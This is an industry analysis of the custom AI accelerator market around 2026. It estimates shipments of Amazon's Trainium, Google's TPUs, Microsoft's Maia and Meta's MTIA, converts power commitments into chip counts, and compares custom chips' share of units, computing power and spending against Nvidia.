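Amazon's chip business has a revenue run rate of more than US$25 billion, according to the company's second-quarter call (Chen 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). A run rate is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year. The figure combines revenue from Trainium, Graviton (a general-purpose processor) and Nitro (the hardware that handles networking and security in Amazon's servers).

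Amazon doesn't break down its chip revenue by product. CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings* reports that Graviton alone had a run rate of several billion dollars in early 2026 and was growing by more than 50% a year. Nitro is harder to separate, since every AWS virtual server runs on it.

Amazon has also widened its definition of the chip business, which explains part of the apparent doubling in its run rate. The figure it gave in February, over $10 billion, covered Trainium and Graviton, and the one it gave in April, over $20 billion, also included Nitro. Jassy said the chip business had grown by nearly 40% in the quarter, Digital Commerce 360 reports, so the February figure would have been about $14 billion on the April definition.

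Dividing even a Trainium-only revenue figure by the cost of a chip would not give shipments, because most of the revenue is rent that customers pay every year on chips Amazon may have installed long before. Dividing $25 billion by the $4,000 that a Trainium2 costs Amazon gives more than 6 million chips a year, nearly three times the number of accelerators Amazon installs from all makers.

From 2027 the revenue will combine rent and sales. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) write in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Jassy confirmed on the third-quarter call that Amazon will sell Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. Selling a chip brings in its full price at once, while renting it out brings in revenue over several years. Surveys of Amazon's sites will also miss the Trainiums in buyers' data centres.

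### Marvell

Marvell is the closest equivalent to Broadcom among Amazon's suppliers, but it handles too few Trainium chips for its revenue to be a good basis for estimating total volumes. Morgan Stanley estimates that 12,000 Trainium3 wafers will go through Marvell in 2026, enough for about 204,000 chips, or one Trainium chip in eight.

The split can also change while the number of Trainiums stays the same. The 20,000 wafers that Morgan Stanley cut from Marvell's allocation in May were enough for up to 340,000 Trainium3s. If Amazon moved that work to Annapurna or Alchip, it still got the chips even though Marvell lost the revenue.

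SemiAnalysis, which Epoch AI quotes, says Amazon bargains hard with its suppliers and leaves Marvell and Alchip much less profit than Broadcom makes on its custom chips. Broadcom's margin of about 60% therefore can't be applied to Marvell. Marvell's data-centre revenue also includes optical and networking chips, and its custom business includes work for customers other than Amazon.

Microsoft appears to be another Marvell customer. After Trainium, Marvell has 5,000 of its 17,000 wafers left, the same number Morgan Stanley allocates to Microsoft's Maia 300. This suggests but does not prove that the bank expects Marvell to supply that chip. If Marvell also produces a TPU for Google, its custom revenue will come from three accelerator families with different prices.

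### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023. The Information reported in June 2025 that the successor, code-named Braga, was at least six months late, which pushed mass production from 2025 into 2026. Microsoft introduced it as Maia 200 in January 2026. Epoch AI leaves Maia out of its chip totals and says only that Microsoft has deployed it "to some degree".

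The best volume estimate for Microsoft's chips is Morgan Stanley's wafer allocation, which implies 116,000 Maia 200s and 55,000 Maia 300s for 2026. Amazon installs one accelerator every 14 seconds, a rate that reaches 116,000 in under three weeks. A rounding error of 1,000 wafers would change the Maia 200 figure by 29,000, or a quarter.

Meta has disclosed slightly more. In March 2026 it said it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips. Epoch AI thinks most of these are the first two generations, MTIA 100 and 200, because Meta had only recently launched MTIA 300. Both older chips have a small fraction of an H100's computing power.

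Meta's payments to Broadcom give a rough check. Meta paid Broadcom $987 million in 2024, a sum it had to disclose because Broadcom's Hock Tan sat on Meta's board. At $2,700 a chip, Epoch AI's price for Google's small TPU v5e, that would buy about 365,000 accelerators, which is consistent with "hundreds of thousands". The true number could be lower if some of the money went to other Broadcom products, or higher if MTIA chips cost less than a v5e. If each chip had a fifth of an H100's speed, as the v5e does, 365,000 would equal about 73,000 H100s, roughly a tenth of the computing power in the TPUs that Google received that year.

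The 65,000 Broadcom wafers that Morgan Stanley does not assign to a product set a loose upper limit on Meta and OpenAI's combined chip supply from Broadcom in 2026. At 8 to 16 packages per wafer, they would yield 520,000 to 1.04 million chips, including any for other Broadcom customers.

### OpenAI and the conversion from gigawatts to chips

In October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced a plan to deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI. Deployment was to begin in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. The first chip, Jalapeño, began shipping in 2026. The agreement is expressed in power, so a chip count has to come from a conversion:

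chips = site power ÷ power per chip, including cooling and networking

A site needs considerably more power per chip than the processor's rating. If an accelerator draws 1,000 watts, the rest of the rack and the network add 40%, and cooling and electrical losses add 20% to that total, each chip needs 1,680 watts of site power. Ten gigawatts would then support about 6 million chips.

Other assumptions give quite different answers:

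| Site power per chip | Chips in 10 gigawatts |
|---|---|
| 1.1 kilowatts | 9.1 million |
| 1.7 kilowatts | 5.9 million |
| 2 kilowatts | 5.0 million |
| 3 kilowatts | 3.3 million |

The first row is close to the ratio in Anthropic's first TPU deal. The last row allows for much larger packages later in the decade. A reasonable range for the whole agreement is therefore 3 million to 9 million chips, or roughly 1 million to 2.6 million a year if OpenAI keeps to the timetable. OpenAI will presumably use several generations of chip before 2030, so no single row is likely to apply to the whole period. The estimate also depends on whether the 10 gigawatts is the power entering the site or only the power reaching the racks. If it is only the power reaching the racks, the example above gives 7.1 million chips instead of 6 million.

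Amazon's large contracts can be converted from power to chips in the same way. OpenAI has committed to about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from 2027, which at 1.1 to 3 kilowatts per chip is 0.7 million to 1.8 million chips. Anthropic's agreement is for "up to" 5 gigawatts, or 1.7 million to 4.5 million chips. But Anthropic's agreement covers current as well as future generations, so the 5 gigawatts may include Trainium2s already in the 1.4 million, and adding the whole contract to existing chips could count those twice.

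These gigawatts are still plans, not shipments, and a plan is more likely to be carried out once someone has committed the money for it. At the $35 billion per gigawatt that SemiAnalysis uses for Google's TPU systems, OpenAI's 10 gigawatts would cost about $350 billion. Amazon expects total capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026. It can buy Trainiums out of that budget and recover the cost from customers, who have promised it more than $225 billion for Trainium capacity. OpenAI has no comparable budget, so its Broadcom chips depend much more on outside finance.

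Capacity can arrive late even when it is financed. Amazon had the money, the site and the customer for a million Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle by the end of 2025, but in February 2026 it still reported "500,000+".

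## What share of AI chips, computing power and spending is custom

Custom accelerators make up a little under half of the high-end AI chips shipping in 2026, and most forecasters expect them to outnumber GPUs in 2027. They have a smaller share of computing power, about a quarter at the end of 2025, and of spending, around 13%. Press reports use "market share" for all three, often without specifying which.

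### By number of chips

In October 2026 DIGITIMES forecast that 25.95 million high-end cloud accelerators would ship in 2027 and that 15.26 million of them (59%) would be custom. Nvidia would remain the largest vendor with 9.1 million chips (35.1%), and Google would ship 8.0 million (30.9%). The growth rates in the same forecast imply that 7.2 million of the 15.8 million chips shipped in 2026, or 46%, would be custom. Nvidia's shipments would grow by 18% in 2027, but its share would fall from 49% to 35%.

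Other forecasters give these shares for custom chips:

| Forecast (all 2026) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES, October | – | 46% (implied) | 59% | – |
| JPMorgan, September | – | 41% | 54% | 55% |
| JPMorgan, October | 32% | – | 56% | – |
| Omdia, August | – | – | under 50% | 51% |

The JPMorgan figures come from 李, in *摩根大通：定制芯片2027年出货占比将超GPU，博通TPU“供应链隐身”不代表订单存疑*, and from 钛媒体's *摩根大通：2027年定制AI芯片出货量占比或超越GPU*. 第一财经's *Omdia：预计2028年AI ASIC出货量将超过GPU* (2026) reports Omdia's forecast of 10.5 million custom chips and 10.1 million GPUs in 2028. DIGITIMES forecasts a similar number of GPUs for 2027, 10.7 million, so the difference between the two firms' forecasts is almost entirely in custom chips.

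Chinese chips may explain part of that disagreement. DIGITIMES's summary doesn't specify whether "ASIC" covers accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend, which isn't custom in the usual sense because Huawei sells it to other companies. Judging by the numbers, it seems to. DIGITIMES's figure for 2026, excluding Google's TPUs, is about 3.8 million custom chips. Morgan Stanley's wafer allocations for Trainium3 and Maia, plus all the Broadcom wafers it leaves unassigned, would produce at most 2.9 million. Chinese chips could account for the difference, but so could leftover Trainium2s. JPMorgan's October forecast for 2027 has more TPUs than DIGITIMES's (9.5 million) but only about 5.3 million other custom chips, compared with DIGITIMES's 7.3 million. This would also fit with only DIGITIMES counting Chinese chips.

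Custom chips would probably still outnumber GPUs in 2027 if Chinese custom chips were excluded. DIGITIMES forecasts 4.6 million more custom chips than GPUs that year, so the lead would disappear only if nearly two thirds of the non-Google custom chips were Chinese.

TrendForce (2026) expects servers with custom chips to make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026 and nearly 40% by 2030. But DIGITIMES forecasts in *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) that Google's TPU servers alone will exceed 40% of the 4.65 million AI servers shipped in 2027. The two firms almost certainly define an AI server differently.

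DIGITIMES forecasts that Google will trail Nvidia in chips but lead it in servers. Both can be true if TPU servers hold fewer chips each. Google's 40 per cent share of 4.65 million servers would be 1.86 million, with an average of 4.3 TPUs in each. The remaining servers would hold an average of 6.4 accelerators.

TrendForce (2025) expected custom chips, including those from Chinese companies, to overtake GPUs in 2026. Judging by DIGITIMES's and JPMorgan's numbers, that forecast was at least a year too early.

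### By computing power

Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives shipments for the fourth quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents, calculated the same way as Epoch AI's:

| Designer | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Google and Amazon together had 26.5%. The table leaves out Microsoft's and Meta's chips, but Epoch AI thinks those two companies produce far fewer than Google and Amazon do.

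Custom chips make up a similar share of all the AI computing power sold so far, roughly a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents (3.1 million to 4.5 million). Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s add about 0.9 million.

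Google accounts for most of the custom AI computing power owned by the big American hyperscalers. The five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Their total was equivalent to about 14 million H100s, and custom chips provided about a third of it. For the four companies other than Google, the custom share was about a tenth.

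Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so the Trainiums that run Anthropic's models count as Amazon's. From 2026, the TPUs that Anthropic buys directly will count as its own.

Custom chips can make up most of the units but less than half of the computing power because the average GPU is faster. DIGITIMES's forecast for 2027 illustrates this, assuming that each TPU has the computing power of 2.5 H100s (the average in Josh You's estimate for Broadcom's third quarter) and that the other custom chips average one H100 (between Trainium2 and Ironwood). By Nvidia's specifications, a B300 equals roughly 2.5 H100s.

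| | Chips, 2027 | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs | 8.0 million | 2.5 | 20.0 million |
| Other custom chips | 7.3 million | 1.0 | 7.3 million |
| GPUs, if all match a B300 | 10.7 million | 2.5 | 26.7 million |
| GPUs, if half are three times as fast | 10.7 million | 5.0 | 53.4 million |

If every GPU is as fast as a B300, custom chips have almost exactly half of the computing power. If half the GPUs are three times as fast as a B300, a reasonable guess for a year when Nvidia is shipping Rubin in volume, the custom share falls to 34%. New TPUs will be faster too, and if each is as fast as 4 H100s, the custom share rises back to 42%.

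H100-equivalents are most accurate for training, Epoch AI notes, so these percentages may understate or overstate how much inference custom chips can handle.

### By spending

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $108 billion in the quarter that ended in late October 2026. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion from AI chips in its fourth fiscal quarter, which covers almost the same three months. If custom accelerators made up 73% of that, as in the previous quarter, they brought in about $16 billion, or 13% of the sum of that and Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

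That percentage depends on what goes into the comparison:

| Custom side of the comparison | Revenue | Share against Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom accelerators, at 60% of its AI revenue | $13.0 billion | 11% |
| Broadcom accelerators, at 73% | $15.8 billion | 13% |
| Accelerators from all design partners | $19.2 billion | 15% |
| All Broadcom AI chips, including networking | $21.7 billion | 17% |

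The table includes the 60% figure because accelerators' share of Broadcom's AI revenue varies. VectorShift puts networking at nearly 40% of that revenue in the second quarter. The third row uses JPMorgan's estimate that Broadcom has 80% to 85% of the custom market. The last row is arguably the fairest comparison with Nvidia, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue also includes networking.

All of these shares are far below the 46% of units, partly because of Nvidia's high margin. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia's $108 billion of sales cost about $27 billion to produce. At a 60% margin, Broadcom's $15.8 billion of sales cost about $6.3 billion. Measured by production cost, the custom share would be 19% instead of 13%.

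Most of the remaining gap comes from what Nvidia sells with each GPU. DIGITIMES's growth rates imply about 7.7 million Nvidia accelerators in 2026. If 2 million of them shipped in the latest quarter, Nvidia earned around $54,000 for each one, compared with about $12,000 for an Ironwood. For that money the buyer gets a larger chip and often much of the rack around it, including general-purpose processors and network switches.

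The design partners' combined sales also exclude much of Amazon's spending on Trainium3, because Amazon's own Annapurna Labs handles most of those chips.

### Counting the same TPU twice

Now that Google sells TPUs as well as using them, the same chip can appear in several companies' revenue. According to 赵's *谷歌财报的四个焦点*, Alphabet buys TPUs as parts of a system, holds them as inventory for a while, and books revenue through Google Cloud when it delivers the system to a customer.

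Broadcom might receive $12,000 for an Ironwood. *AI推理时代，TPU需求炸裂式扩张! 大摩：谷歌百万颗TPU撬动2000亿美元云计算收入* (金融界, 2026) values a potential order for a million TPUs at about $35 billion, which suggests Google would then sell the chip in a complete system for about $35,000. If the buyer is a cloud company, it might earn another $70,000 by renting the chip out, as Google does. The three companies would report $117,000 of revenue from a chip and system that cost the final owner $35,000. This chain of sales is realistic because Oracle plans to rent out TPUs.

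Morgan Stanley forecasts that Google's TPU revenue will be $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, according to the same 金融界 article. The bank assumes a price of $27 billion per gigawatt and a gross margin of 30%. At that price, the 2027 revenue represents about 3.1 gigawatts. At that margin, about $59 billion of it would pay for chips and other hardware, and Broadcom and MediaTek would already have counted part of that as their own revenue. Adding Google's $84 billion to Broadcom's 2027 AI revenue would therefore overstate the custom market by tens of billions of dollars.

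Other analysts' forecasts are similar. EconoTimes' *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028* (2026) reports that Evercore expects $75 billion of sales to outside customers in 2027. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites an estimate of $138 billion for 2028.

### Suppliers' forecasts of their own market

Broadcom and its competitors publish forecasts of the size of the custom chip market. They have a reason to be optimistic, since investors value them partly on those forecasts, but they also know their customers' plans better than any outside analyst.

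In December 2024 Broadcom estimated its serviceable market for fiscal 2027 at $60 billion to $90 billion, meaning the total that three customers would spend on accelerators and networking. It did not expect to win all of that spending. By September 2026 it was forecasting AI revenue of about $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

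The earlier estimate and the later figure cover different customers, so comparing them doesn't show that the earlier one was too low. Broadcom now has six customers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It expects Anthropic to deploy 5 gigawatts of its chips in 2027 and OpenAI 1.3 gigawatts. Broadcom's forecasts imply $10 billion to $12 billion of its chips per gigawatt, so those two would account for $63 billion to $73 billion of the $115 billion. That leaves $42 billion to $52 billion for the other four customers, which is below the low end of the earlier estimate.

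That range should also include Google's spending with MediaTek, because Broadcom could have competed for it. Ansari (2026) gives a consensus forecast of NT$535 billion, or about $17 billion, for MediaTek's custom AI revenue in 2027. If most of that comes from Google, the original customers' spending would be around $60 billion to $70 billion. The old estimate looks about right for the customers it covered, and the growth beyond it came from AI companies it left out.

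Those AI companies also make the 2028 target riskier. Millward reports that Broadcom's Hock Tan expects to ship $350 billion of AI chips in two years, for about 30 gigawatts of computing. Broadcom says about 21 of those gigawatts are for Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which can yet pay for them from its own cash flow. In June Broadcom set up a financing scheme with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to cover more than 20 gigawatts for the two companies. Outside investors provide the money, but Broadcom may guarantee part of the hardware's resale value, so it could bear some of the loss if a customer ran into financial trouble.

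Tan called the forecast cautious and said Broadcom could ship significantly more. He also warned that customers might not install all the chips within the two years, so the computing power could arrive late even if Broadcom hits its revenue target.

Ansari reports that MediaTek is aiming for up to 20% of the custom accelerator market by 2027, up from an earlier target of 10% to 15%. MediaTek's forecast revenue would be about 17% of its and Broadcom's combined accelerator sales, so the target is plausible if the TPU 8t ships on time.

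Marvell's estimates are harder to test. In 2024 it told investors that its data-centre market would be worth $75 billion in 2028. In 2025 it raised that to $94 billion, including $55 billion for custom chips, and said it was aiming for a 20% share. These figures cover networking and storage chips as well as accelerators. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Marvell raises its 2028 revenue target to $20 billion on AI demand* (2026), which relies on a social media post, reports a new target from October 2026, but that target is for Marvell's own revenue, so it can't be used to check an estimate of the whole market.

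JPMorgan estimates that Broadcom and Marvell together have about 90% of a custom chip market worth $60 billion to $70 billion in 2026. Subtracting Broadcom's 80% to 85% leaves Marvell with only 5% to 10%, or $3 billion to $7 billion.

### Will the custom share keep rising?

Tan argues that a chip designed around one company's models will run them better than any GPU. He says OpenAI's Jalapeño can run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU, but he is selling the chip and gave no independent benchmark. The argument that custom chips provide computing power at a lower cost doesn't depend on his claim, because they had about 26% of computing power at the end of 2025 and probably a smaller share of spending.

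The growth of inference also favors custom chips. The 金融界 article argues that they suit mature models that run at high volume, where the operator can tune the hardware to a stable workload and keep it busy. It cites Google's claim that the TPU 8i offers up to 80% better price-performance in inference than Ironwood.

The best evidence for further growth is that companies other than Google are now committing money to TPUs. According to Parekh, over two days in late October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them, and Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing showed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them. Google has a five-year supply agreement with Broadcom, running to 2031, in which TPU revenue rises every year, according to 李. TrendForce expects Meta to speed up deployment of its own chips in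 2027, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

The 金融界 article says that training frontier models, and any work where the algorithms change quickly, still depends on GPUs' programmability and on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Cloud companies also need GPUs because their customers ask for them. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Amazon, which have the largest custom programmes, each accounted for about 8% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024 and 9% in 2025. Epoch AI inferred those shares from analysts' estimates and Nvidia's disclosures, so the increase is uncertain, but reports of large Blackwell orders make a sharp fall unlikely.

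Custom projects also run late. Microsoft's Maia slipped by at least six months, and Tan says that Broadcom's TPU 8i shipped before MediaTek's TPU 8t even though work on the 8t began earlier. Tan has an incentive to say this because MediaTek is a competitor. Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year, so a custom chip that arrives a year late may have to compete with a much faster GPU than its designers planned for. Google's move to a six-month cycle reduces that risk for TPUs, but no other hyperscaler has shown that it can match that pace.

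Nvidia's sales are still growing quickly. In March 2026 the company doubled its revenue target for Blackwell and Rubin to $1 trillion over 2025 to 2027, TrendForce reports. Broadcom's AI revenue for fiscal 2025 to 2027 totals $193 billion, including its forecast for 2027. Omdia expects GPUs to bring in more revenue than custom chips until at least 2032, because GPU prices are high and still rising.

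These arguments are mostly compatible, because the case for custom chips is strongest when measured in units and the case for GPUs when measured in revenue. Custom chips' share of units will very probably rise in 2027 because customers have already placed so many orders, but JPMorgan expects it to gain only one more percentage point in 2028.

The spending share should rise more slowly. If accelerators remain about 70% of Broadcom's AI revenue, Broadcom and MediaTek would together sell about $98 billion of custom chips in 2027 and $206 billion in 2028. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is already $431 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate. Even if that revenue stopped growing today, the two companies' custom chips would account for about 19% of the combined total in 2027 and 32% in 2028.
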